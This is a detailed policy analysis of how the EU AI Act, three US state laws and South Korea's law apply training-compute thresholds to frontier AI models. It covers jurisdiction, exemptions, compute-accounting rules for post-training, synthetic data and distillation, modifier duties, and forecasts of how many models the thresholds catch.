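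The company's own use also has to take place in the Union, so a developer whose Dublin staff use the model is more exposed to the Act than one that restricts it to San Francisco. Pistillo points to another clause in Article 2, which covers foreign companies when the output of an AI system is used in the Union, for example if staff in Paris work with research results that the model produced in California. But this clause applies to systems, and the Act imposes few duties on most systems, so by itself it is a weak basis for requiring the assessments that apply to models above 10²⁵.

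### Exemptions

**Research.** The AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company might claim this exemption for an internal model used only for AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is too narrow for that, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the product reaches the market or enters service. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would probably be exempt, and a model that speeds up development of the company's next product would not. The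 analogy is less useful for judging the scale of research, because a tonne has no obvious equivalent in FLOP.

**Universities.** New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California and the Illinois bill have no such exemption. If a private university in New York published a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be exempt in New York but have duties under California's law and the Illinois bill. The largest private universities take in billions of dollars a year, so they would also count as large frontier developers under both.

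**Government and national security.** New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, which leaves out public laboratories. California doesn't define the word, but US courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government, and states have little power to regulate federal agencies anyway. Private contractors are still covered, but California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a secrecy clause could remove the duty to publish a release report. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, but the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea also excludes AI used only for defence or national security.

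**Open weights and small firms.** The AI Act exempts providers of openly licensed models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights and certain other information, unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk. The state laws have no open-weight exemption, and their definition of deployment includes letting third parties copy or modify a model. Small firms get the most relief in the United States, where the heavier duties depend on revenue. The EU has no equivalent test, although recital 109 calls for obligations proportionate to the type of provider.

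### The six cases

The table applies the five laws as they will stand on 1 January 2027. It assumes that the US developer and the start-up are based in California, that the start-up releases its model worldwide, and that models above 10²⁶ meet South Korea's additional criteria. Case (f) has two rows because the result depends on who carries out the run.

| Run | EU | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea | Laws that apply |
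|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Large US developer, 3 × 10²⁶, released worldwide | Yes. Offered in the EU, with notice once it expects to pass 10²⁵ | Yes. Trains the model, from the start of training | Yes. Customers in the state, from release (earlier if it trains or runs the model there) | Yes. Customers in the state, by release at the latest | Yes. Korean users, by release at the latest | 5 |
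| (b) Same developer, 6 × 10²⁵, released worldwide | Yes. As in (a) | Whistleblower rules only | No | No | No | 1, plus one set of rules in California |
| (c) Same developer, 3 × 10²⁶, internal use only | Disputed. Depends on use in the EU | Yes. Trains the model, from the start of training | Only if it trains or runs the model there | Disputed without a local link | Probably not. No Korean market or users | 1 to 4 |
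| (d) Start-up with $50 million revenue, 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes. Full duties, timing as in (a) | Yes. Lighter duties, from the start of training | Yes. Lighter duties, timing as in (a) | Yes. Timing as in (a) | 5 |
| (e) Chinese developer, 5 × 10²⁵, free weights in Europe | Yes. Offered in the EU, timing as in (a) | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| (f) US federal laboratory, 2 × 10²⁶, own use | No | Almost certainly not | No | No | No | 0 |
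| (f) Private New York university, 2 × 10²⁶, published weights | Disputed. Research and commercial activity | Yes. No exemption, from training or release | No, if academic research | Yes. No exemption, by release at the latest | Unclear. Must be an AI business operator | 2 to 4 |

In case (b), California's partial coverage comes from its whistleblower rules. Most of SB 53 concerns frontier models, but these rules protect safety staff who report a serious danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. The company is a frontier developer because of its larger model in case (a), so staff who warn about the smaller one are also protected. Illinois does not protect these staff because its whistleblower rules are limited to frontier models. A voluntary federal framework might also cover the model. According to Crowell & Moring, the framework sets no compute threshold and leaves that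 question to the director of the National Security Agency.

In case (c), the number of laws that apply depends on choices that have little to do with risk. If the company trains the model in Texas and only its San Francisco staff use it, only California's regime clearly applies. If it also gives staff in Manhattan access, the model is operating in New York. If it adds an office in Dublin, Pistillo's argument from recital 97 could apply.

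At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, the start-up's run in case (d) would cost about $140 million, nearly three times its annual revenue, so investors must have paid for most of it. The start-up is subject to as many laws as the large developer in case (a). It has the EU's full systemic-risk duties, but in the three states it has only the lighter duties, with no civil penalties for breaching them. California does let safety staff sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, and the court can award them legal fees.

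The university in case (f) has two possible defences in the EU. It could argue that it is exempt because it developed the model solely for scientific research. Hacker and co-authors, whom Pistillo cites, think this exemption arguably ends with public release, because people can then use the model for anything. The university could also argue that a non-profit body publishing a model for free is not carrying out a commercial activity. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, that question is decided case by case, based on factors such as how regularly the organisation supplies products and what it intends.

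### Legal reach and the power to enforce

In case (e), the EU has a strong legal claim. Releasing a model for free can count as placing it on the market, and the Commission's guidelines give uploading it to a public repository as an example. The provider's location doesn't matter, and the open-weight relief doesn't apply above 10²⁵. The Chinese developer must notify the Commission, assess systemic risks and appoint a representative in the Union, just as a US developer must. China's own rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China and set no compute threshold.

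The Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3 per cent of their annual worldwide turnover since 2 August 2026, Mondaq reports. For a year before that, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce with fines. It would still struggle to collect from a company with no assets in Europe, because courts rarely collect another government's administrative fines. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, and a hosting site might remove the files, but neither step deletes the copies people have already downloaded.

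The Commission's power over a developer in practice depends on what else the developer does in Europe. A Chinese company that also sells cloud services there has customers and property at risk. A start-up whose only European product is a free model file has very little at risk, and may decide that it would lose less by ignoring the Commission than by complying.

A developer could also state clearly that its model is not for use in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider. The Commission can enforce the rules against that company, but the company did not train the model and may know little about how it was made.

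If the Chinese model had been trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, California's SB 53, read literally, would cover its developer. But the attorney general could seek a penalty only if the developer counted as large, and would then have the same difficulty collecting it.

### Classifying the gaps

One way to classify a gap is to ask which fact about the run would have to change for a given law to apply.

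| Type of gap | Example | Change that would bring the run in |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Case (b), if the developer keeps the model out of the EU | More than 10²⁶ operations, for the US states |
| Person | Case (f), federal laboratory, under New York and Illinois law | A private company does the training |
| Place | Case (c), with use only in San Francisco, under New York law | Staff in New York use the model |
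| Timing | Case (a) in New York during internal use, if the company trains and runs the model elsewhere | Release to customers in New York |
| Exemption | Case (f), private New York university, under New York law | The work is no longer academic research |

Some runs fall outside a law for more than one reason. If New York changed its law's definition of a person to include public bodies, the law would still not cover a federal laboratory in New Mexico that used its model only on site, because the laboratory would have no link to New York. The lightly regulated start-up in case (d) doesn't fit the table because every law covers it, so its gap is a partial one based on the person.

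Only the gaps based on size depend on the compute threshold. The federal laboratory's run and the model used only in San Francisco already exceed all five thresholds, so lowering the thresholds would not cover either. For anyone worried about loss of control, the internal model is probably the more serious omission, since companies tend to use their most capable models internally first. A gap based on timing may close when the company releases the model, but by then its staff may have used it for months to build the next one.

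## How training compute is measured and added up

A developer can sometimes move a model across a threshold by changing which computation it counts. Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, the long initial run in which a language model learns to predict text. It then uses another 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the computer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold if only pre-training counts, but including reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP and gives the company systemic-risk duties.

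The most detailed accounting rules are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on these guidelines, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote a framework for the Commission's research service while the guidelines were being prepared, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* gives the principles favoured by an association of large AI companies. California's SB 53 is much briefer. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material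 modifications.

| Computation | EU guidelines, for the 10²⁵ threshold | California SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | No specific rule |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts if the data are private, including discarded samples | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | No specific rule | No specific rule |
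| Failed and exploratory runs | Do not count if only people learn from them | No specific rule | Discarded branches do not count |
| Recomputation to save memory | Does not count | No specific rule | Does not count |
| Number formats | All precisions count equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count | All operations count equally |
| Permitted error | 30 per cent | None stated | Simplifications that change the total by less than 5 per cent |

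### The growth of reasoning training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. The known scaling laws also described pre-training, and counting fine-tuning would mean measuring a model again each time another company adapted it. But Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements made after pre-training could match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which suggests that a little compute at this stage can matter a great deal.

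The argument from size has since weakened. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind policy writers estimated that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute at the time the EU drafted the AI Act. By contrast, reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. Over 8,000 steps of this training, the model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent. The reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. o1 scored 77 per cent on a set of hard science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o, though it also spent longer on each answer.

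Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four to five times a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute would match it in about four to seven months. Growth that fast cannot last, because reasoning training would soon need more chips than the developer has. Outsiders can't easily tell how much reasoning training grew. When Erben and colleagues wrote their report, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

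It was unclear at first whether the AI Act counted compute used after pre-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), written before the guidelines came out, suggested that the 10²⁵ threshold might miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators interpreted "cumulative" quite broadly. The Commission's guidelines then adopted a broad interpretation, counting any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues had recommended the same default, with exclusions only under clear criteria. Heim, a leading advocate of counting only pre-training compute, co-wrote that recommendation.

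In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers, and producing them does not itself change any parameters. The annex doesn't mention these attempts, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so the compute used to produce them probably counts. It can be a large part of the total. A model performs about two operations per parameter to produce a token and six to train on one, so if it trains on a quarter of the text it produces, producing the text takes more compute than the training.

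### Synthetic data and distillation

The same arithmetic applies to synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are the best tenth of 10 trillion that the developer generated with a private 400-billion-parameter model, using another 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 10 trillion, including the discarded text, because the developer could not have picked the best tenth without generating the rest. The total is therefore 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model over the EU threshold mainly because of text that was not used to train it.

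A developer does not have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The Commission excludes this compute because a company that collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which of it came from a model. Read literally, however, the exclusion also applies to a company that generated the data itself. If the developer in the example published all 10 trillion tokens, it could report 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stay below the threshold, even though the model would be identical.

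Generating synthetic data can use a substantial share of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent of the model's pre-training compute, although it calls phi-4 an extreme case. Developers also use models to filter data and to build practice environments with tasks and marking schemes. It is harder to say which of that work belongs in the training compute total.

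Distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher), raises a larger problem. The result depends on the compute used to train the teacher, produce the teacher's outputs, and train the student. The annex counts the compute used to train the student, and probably the compute used to produce the outputs if they are private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

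The total therefore depends heavily on how a developer reuses a large model. Suppose the large model took 30 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the developer copies its parameters and trains them for another 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 30.8 × 10²⁵, because the annex counts the compute behind copied or merged parameters. If the developer instead uses 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a new, smaller model to imitate the large one, the total is 0.8 × 10²⁵ plus the compute used to generate the large model's outputs. That total may still be below the EU threshold.

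The case for the exclusion is that a student is usually weaker than its teacher, and that adding 30 × 10²⁵ to every student's total would put even tiny models under the heaviest duties. But a student can keep most of what the teacher learned. DistilBERT, an early example described by Epoch AI, preserved 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Meta distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one. Under today's laws, the main safeguard against a powerful student below the threshold is the European Commission's power to designate it. New York's original distillation clause would have been another safeguard.

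The annex also excludes reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this a serious omission because the quality of the scores largely determines what reinforcement learning achieves.

Distillation, synthetic data and reward models all let a developer use compute to improve a model's abilities without counting all of it toward the official total. *Beyond Training* lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier capabilities from a model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using much more compute when the model runs. For the first three, the annex counts the earlier compute, though the total may still be below the threshold. It doesn't count compute used to run the finished model for users.

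### Discarded work, number formats and error

Companies train many models that they never release. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. The annex excludes work that helped only by teaching people something, such as research that led to a more efficient method. These tests usually give the same result. If a company trains five candidates and releases the best, the Forum would count one run. The annex would probably do the same, although it treats the very similar case of choosing the best ten of 100 samples differently. If the company instead averages the five models' parameters, all five runs count in the EU.

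Developers sometimes recalculate intermediate results during training because storing them would take too much memory. Recalculating all of them adds roughly one more forward pass, or two operations to the usual six, so including this work would raise the count by about a third. Both the Forum and the Commission leave it out because it doesn't improve the model's abilities.

Number formats cause confusion because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission and the Forum count every operation as one, whatever its precision, so a developer that estimates compute from chip time has to use the peak speed for the format it used, or its estimate may be off by a factor of two. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so a training run done in integer arithmetic would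 fall outside it if a court read the text literally. The three state laws avoid this gap. Heim and Koessler preferred the term "operations" because the formats used in training could change.

The EU's 30 per cent margin of error matters most near the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model reported at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used up to about 1.3 × 10²⁵, so its provider could have exceeded the threshold but filed no notice because of an honest estimate. A model reported at 2.3 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold across the whole margin, from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵. A provider whose estimate before training is below the threshold must still track compute throughout the model's life, because later reinforcement learning may raise the total enough to require notification.

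Outsiders' estimates have much larger errors because only the developer knows how close the chips came to their peak speed. The annex estimates one model's compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 370,000 hours on H100 chips and an assumed 50 per cent of peak speed. At 30 per cent, the low end of Epoch AI's usual range, the estimate would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Regulators therefore depend heavily on what developers report. In the EU, a notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The Commission can also fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Erben and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large computing clusters, and comparing estimates based on chip time with estimates based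 on the model's structure. A developer that understated the length of a run would then have to falsify its chip records as well.

Some researchers want chips to count their own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that Nvidia's H100 already has suitable counters, but that they are meant for debugging, so someone determined to cheat could probably tamper with them. More secure designs would take years to develop and deploy. Even a perfect counter would include failed runs, recomputation and safety tests, and someone would still have to sort the operations into legal categories.

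### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a modification does this if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

The rule is relative because the compute needed to modify a model depends on the model's size. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on another trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute as training a model of 10 billion on the same number. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, companies that modify large models would reach it after training on far fewer tokens than companies that modify small ones.

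The modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

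The rule requires the original model's training compute, which the modifier may not know. According to the FAQ, providers include this figure in the documents they prepare for authorities but not in those they prepare for companies building on the model. If the modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't.

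The fallback can be far stricter than the normal rule. If the original model was trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP and has no systemic risk, a third of its training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times the fallback threshold. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask the original developer for the true figure, but the developer gains little by sharing it and may regard it as a trade secret.

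The amount of compute used to modify a model is also a weak guide to how dangerous the change is. *Beyond Training* found that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. Removing them with a tiny fraction of the original compute would fall far below the one-third line but could still change the risk substantially. The Commission could argue that its underlying test still applies, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

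The guidelines are also unclear about what happens when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose a model starts at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one company adds 30 per cent, and another adds 30 per cent to the result. The total is now just over 10²⁶ FLOP. If each company compares the compute it added with the compute of the model it received, neither becomes a provider.

### One base model and three modifiers

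Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes its parameters. Three other companies each train their own copy of the base model further. A translation company uses 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a bank uses 2.5 × 10²⁵, and a phone maker later uses 4.5 × 10²⁵. All four companies offer their models in the EU and the United States, and none has trained any other large model. The table gives compute in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

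| Company | Own compute | Model's cumulative total | Addition as share of original | Duties in the EU | Duties under the three US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | 6 | 6 | – | Systemic-risk duties | None |
| Translation company | 0.5 | 6.5 | 8% | None as a model provider | None |
| Bank | 2.5 | 8.5 | 42% | Systemic-risk duties | None |
| Phone maker | 4.5 | 10.5 | 75% | Systemic-risk duties | Probably as a frontier developer |

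The translation company's model is more than six times over the EU threshold, yet only the base developer has duties, and those duties apply to the original model. This makes sense if the translation work changed the model little. But if the base developer had kept its compute figure secret and the translation company could not estimate it, the company's 0.5 units would exceed the fallback threshold of 0.33 units, and it would have the same duties as the bank.

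The number of regulated models also depends on how the companies divide the work. If the base developer had done the bank's extra training itself, the EU would treat the result as a later stage of the same model, because everything a provider does to its model after pre-training is part of that model's lifecycle. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the base developer's online service, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and who controls the parameters may be an important factor.

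In the United States, the phone maker's position depends on how courts read the word "trained" in the definition of a frontier developer. The phone maker did 43 per cent of the work on its model, so it could argue that it never trained anything with more than 10²⁶ operations. The better reading is that it's covered, because the law counts the model's total compute, including later modifications to the original run. Otherwise two companies could each do half of a very large run and neither would be covered. The same argument applies in New York and Illinois. South Korea also counts cumulative compute, and would probably cover the phone maker if its model met the other criteria.

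The base developer did 57 per cent of the training computation for the phone maker's model, but it probably has no duties under the state laws because its own model had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations when training finished. Those laws don't require it to tell the phone maker how much compute it used, so the phone maker might not know that it had become a frontier developer.

Smaller companies risk being regulated for minor changes to a model that is already above 10²⁶ operations. A start-up that fine-tunes such a model with one-thousandth of the original compute is normally not a provider in the EU. California's compute test, however, sets no minimum share, so the result is still a frontier model, and the start-up has arguably trained it. According to National Law Review, developers must publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a start-up that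 changed little might not owe one. It could still have to report incidents.

### When double counting matters

Without the phone maker's model, the other three models' cumulative totals add up to 21 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the companies used only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The sum is higher because it counts the base model's 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP three times, once for its developer and once for each of the two companies that built on it.

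If a base model took *b* units of compute and *n* companies each build on it directly, adding up the cumulative totals for all the models overstates the compute used by *n* × *b*, regardless of how much compute the companies add. In this example, two companies build on a base model that took 6 units, so the overstatement is 12 units. If 1,000 companies each added 0.01 units to the same base model, the cumulative totals would add up to 6,016 units, although only 16 units were used.

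This does no harm when a threshold triggers duties, because the regulator looks at each model separately and does not need to add up the totals. The bank and the base developer may duplicate some work, since both must assess risks from the same pre-training, but a shared risk assessment would address that better than a lower compute figure.

A ceiling on the size of any single model should also use the cumulative total. Otherwise, a developer could evade it by passing a half-trained model to another company.

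A cap on all developers' combined compute needs a different accounting method. Under a cap of 15 units, the three models would appear to exceed the limit by 6 units when 6 units actually remained. The regulator could avoid this by counting only the compute each company adds, much as national accounts avoid counting flour again in the price of bread. It would also have to include failed runs, distillation teachers and reward models, which the EU's cumulative totals leave out. Adding up those totals can therefore count some compute more than once and miss other compute, and a single adjustment cannot correct both errors.

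Statistics have the same problem. In the example, a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has three entries that all come from one pre-training run. If the list grew to ten, the seven new entries could come from seven new large runs or from seven companies fine-tuning an old model. The Frontier Model Forum would limit this by having developers report only the best version of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. That would make the list easier to read but hide the compute spent on the other versions.

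The EU's notices might give a better total than a list of models. A provider must report the compute that triggered its duty to notify. For the bank, that is arguably the 2.5 units it added. The base developer would report 6 units and the translation company nothing, so the notices would add up to 8.5 of the 9 units spent. If the bank instead reported its model's cumulative total of 8.5 units, the notices would add up to 14.5. The guidelines don't say which figure a modifier should report.

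## How many models the thresholds catch

Few AI developers publish their training compute, so most counts of the models above a threshold rest on outsiders' estimates. The counts all show that the number above any fixed threshold is rising. But figures Anthropic released in December 2026 suggest that outsiders had overestimated the training compute of some leading models, which casts doubt on forecasts for the 10²⁶ threshold in particular.

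### A list of models above 10²⁵

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models that had probably passed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. To find them, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies with enough chips for very large training runs. It also searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold, and looked through the most-downloaded large models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

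Epoch AI calculated compute directly where developers had published enough details, and otherwise usually estimated it from test scores. It rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. OpenAI's o3, for example, is on the list because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for a run of that size. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The true number could have been as high as 55, or higher still if the search missed any models.

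Of the 25 models with a training compute figure, 23 fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The two above that range are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. In mid-2025, raising a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would have excluded nearly all of these models.

Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A regulator that mainly reviews company-wide safety frameworks would have had about a third as much to read as one that reviews every model.

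Epoch AI tested its score-based method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. Errors of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a nearby threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold of 10²⁵. The method also wrongly placed a mid-sized Llama 3 model above that threshold.

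The method is also likely to overestimate training compute as techniques improve, because it infers compute from ability, and newer models can reach the same score with less compute. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

### Two forecasts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. It combines assumptions about investment in computing, the share of it that goes to training, and how developers divide training compute among models of different sizes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of training. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below that run roughly as they were between 2010 and 2024, and samples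 models from that distribution for each year.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The low and high figures are the ends of a 90 per cent interval in Kumar and Manning's forecast, but separate scenarios in Epoch AI's. In Epoch AI's low scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion for the largest computing cluster. The middle scenario continues past trends, with the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year and a $200 billion cluster by 2030. In the high scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion. Epoch AI reduced its investment figures for the middle and high scenarios after finding that the projected runs together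 would need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030.

The two forecasts are fairly consistent. If the count in Epoch AI's middle scenario grew at a constant rate from 30 to 235, it would reach about 120 at the start of 2029, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their range. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database and would share any error in it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they used separate data.

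Both also show each year adding more models to the count than the last, because few models use nearly as much training compute as the largest run and many more use less. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a tenth the size of the largest run in about 17 months. From then on, the threshold also catches second-tier developers and the leaders' mid-sized models.

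A threshold that moves with the largest run avoids most of this growth. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Epoch AI's middle scenario has 11 such models in 2030, though its other scenarios range from 3 to 56. In theory the regulator's workload is steadier, but the regulator has to know the size of the largest run. If the largest known run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵, but it should be four times higher if a company has secretly completed a run of 2 × 10²⁷.

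### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI warns that its forecast is likely to undercount models, especially for thresholds far below the largest runs. The forecast covers only "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically significant or the best at some task. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. It thought the full number of published models above 10²³ could easily be four times its projection. The undercount is smaller at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, because a model that costs tens of millions of dollars usually attracts attention.

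Epoch AI's count can also differ from the EU's for even the largest models, because Epoch AI counts only training runs that start from scratch. It therefore treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. Under EU law, a heavily modified model can count separately. The more companies build on each other's large models, the further the number of regulated models will exceed Epoch AI's count.

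The forecasts for 10²⁵ look plausible when compared with the 33 models on the mid-2025 list. Those models appeared in a little over two years after GPT-4, or about 15 a year. Developers would have to add about 20 a year, only a modest acceleration, to reach Kumar and Manning's low figure of 103 by the end of 2028, and about 38 a year to reach the median.

The forecasts for 10²⁶ are harder to reconcile with the public record. Epoch AI's 2026 summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is only slightly more than Grok-3, released in February 2025. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok-3's level, it would have reached about 2.3 × 10²⁷ by February 2026. Either the largest runs stopped growing at that rate, or developers stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to detect the larger ones.

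Some evidence suggests that growth slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the leading companies invested heavily in more efficient algorithms and used a lot of their compute for experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a large run. A company that does this may use more compute than ever while producing fewer models above a threshold.

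### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), that threshold is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. Some outside estimates were in the same range as the latter figure. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov had estimated the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

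On 4 December, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also said that public estimates had typically been too high. Many of the models used far less, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* also reports. Sacks's comparison therefore does not hold for most of Anthropic's recent models, which used less than ten times the proposed threshold and may be below it.

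California and the EU both count post-training compute toward their thresholds, so it matters whether the figure includes it. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. If so, it is close to what the state laws measure. It is unclear from the disclosure how Anthropic treated the compute for synthetic data.

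Anthropic has given an upper limit for most of its models but no individual figures, and it has not said which models are the exceptions. Its statement is still better evidence than the estimates it corrects, because Anthropic has the records. The company also had little to gain from understating its compute. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that disclosure had a competitive downside, and argued for a lower legal threshold that would probably cover more Claude models.

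### How an estimate can be three times too high

Nesov's revisions after the disclosure show where such estimates go wrong. Nesov had worked partly from the price of using Anthropic's Opus 4 models and the company's likely profit margin, because a higher running cost implies a larger model, and a larger model implies more training. The resulting estimate was about 650 billion active parameters, with 120 tokens of training text for each.

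If a developer uses *r* tokens per parameter, the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token becomes

C ≈ 6 × P × (r × P) = 6 × r × P².

Nesov's earlier inputs of 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter give 6 × 120 × (650 × 10⁹)², or about 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To fit the disclosure, Nesov now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier figure.

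The compute estimate depends on the square of the parameter count, so reducing that count by less than a third is enough to cut the estimate by more than half. Halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. An informed outsider might believe either change, and together they move the estimate from three times the American thresholds to below them. The new figures are also guesses, chosen to fit one new fact.

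Epoch AI had been more cautious about the first Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. It estimated the model's training compute at between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, with a central estimate above 10²⁶, and labelled the estimate speculative. Anyone who used the central figure to decide whether California's law would cover a similar model could easily have been wrong.

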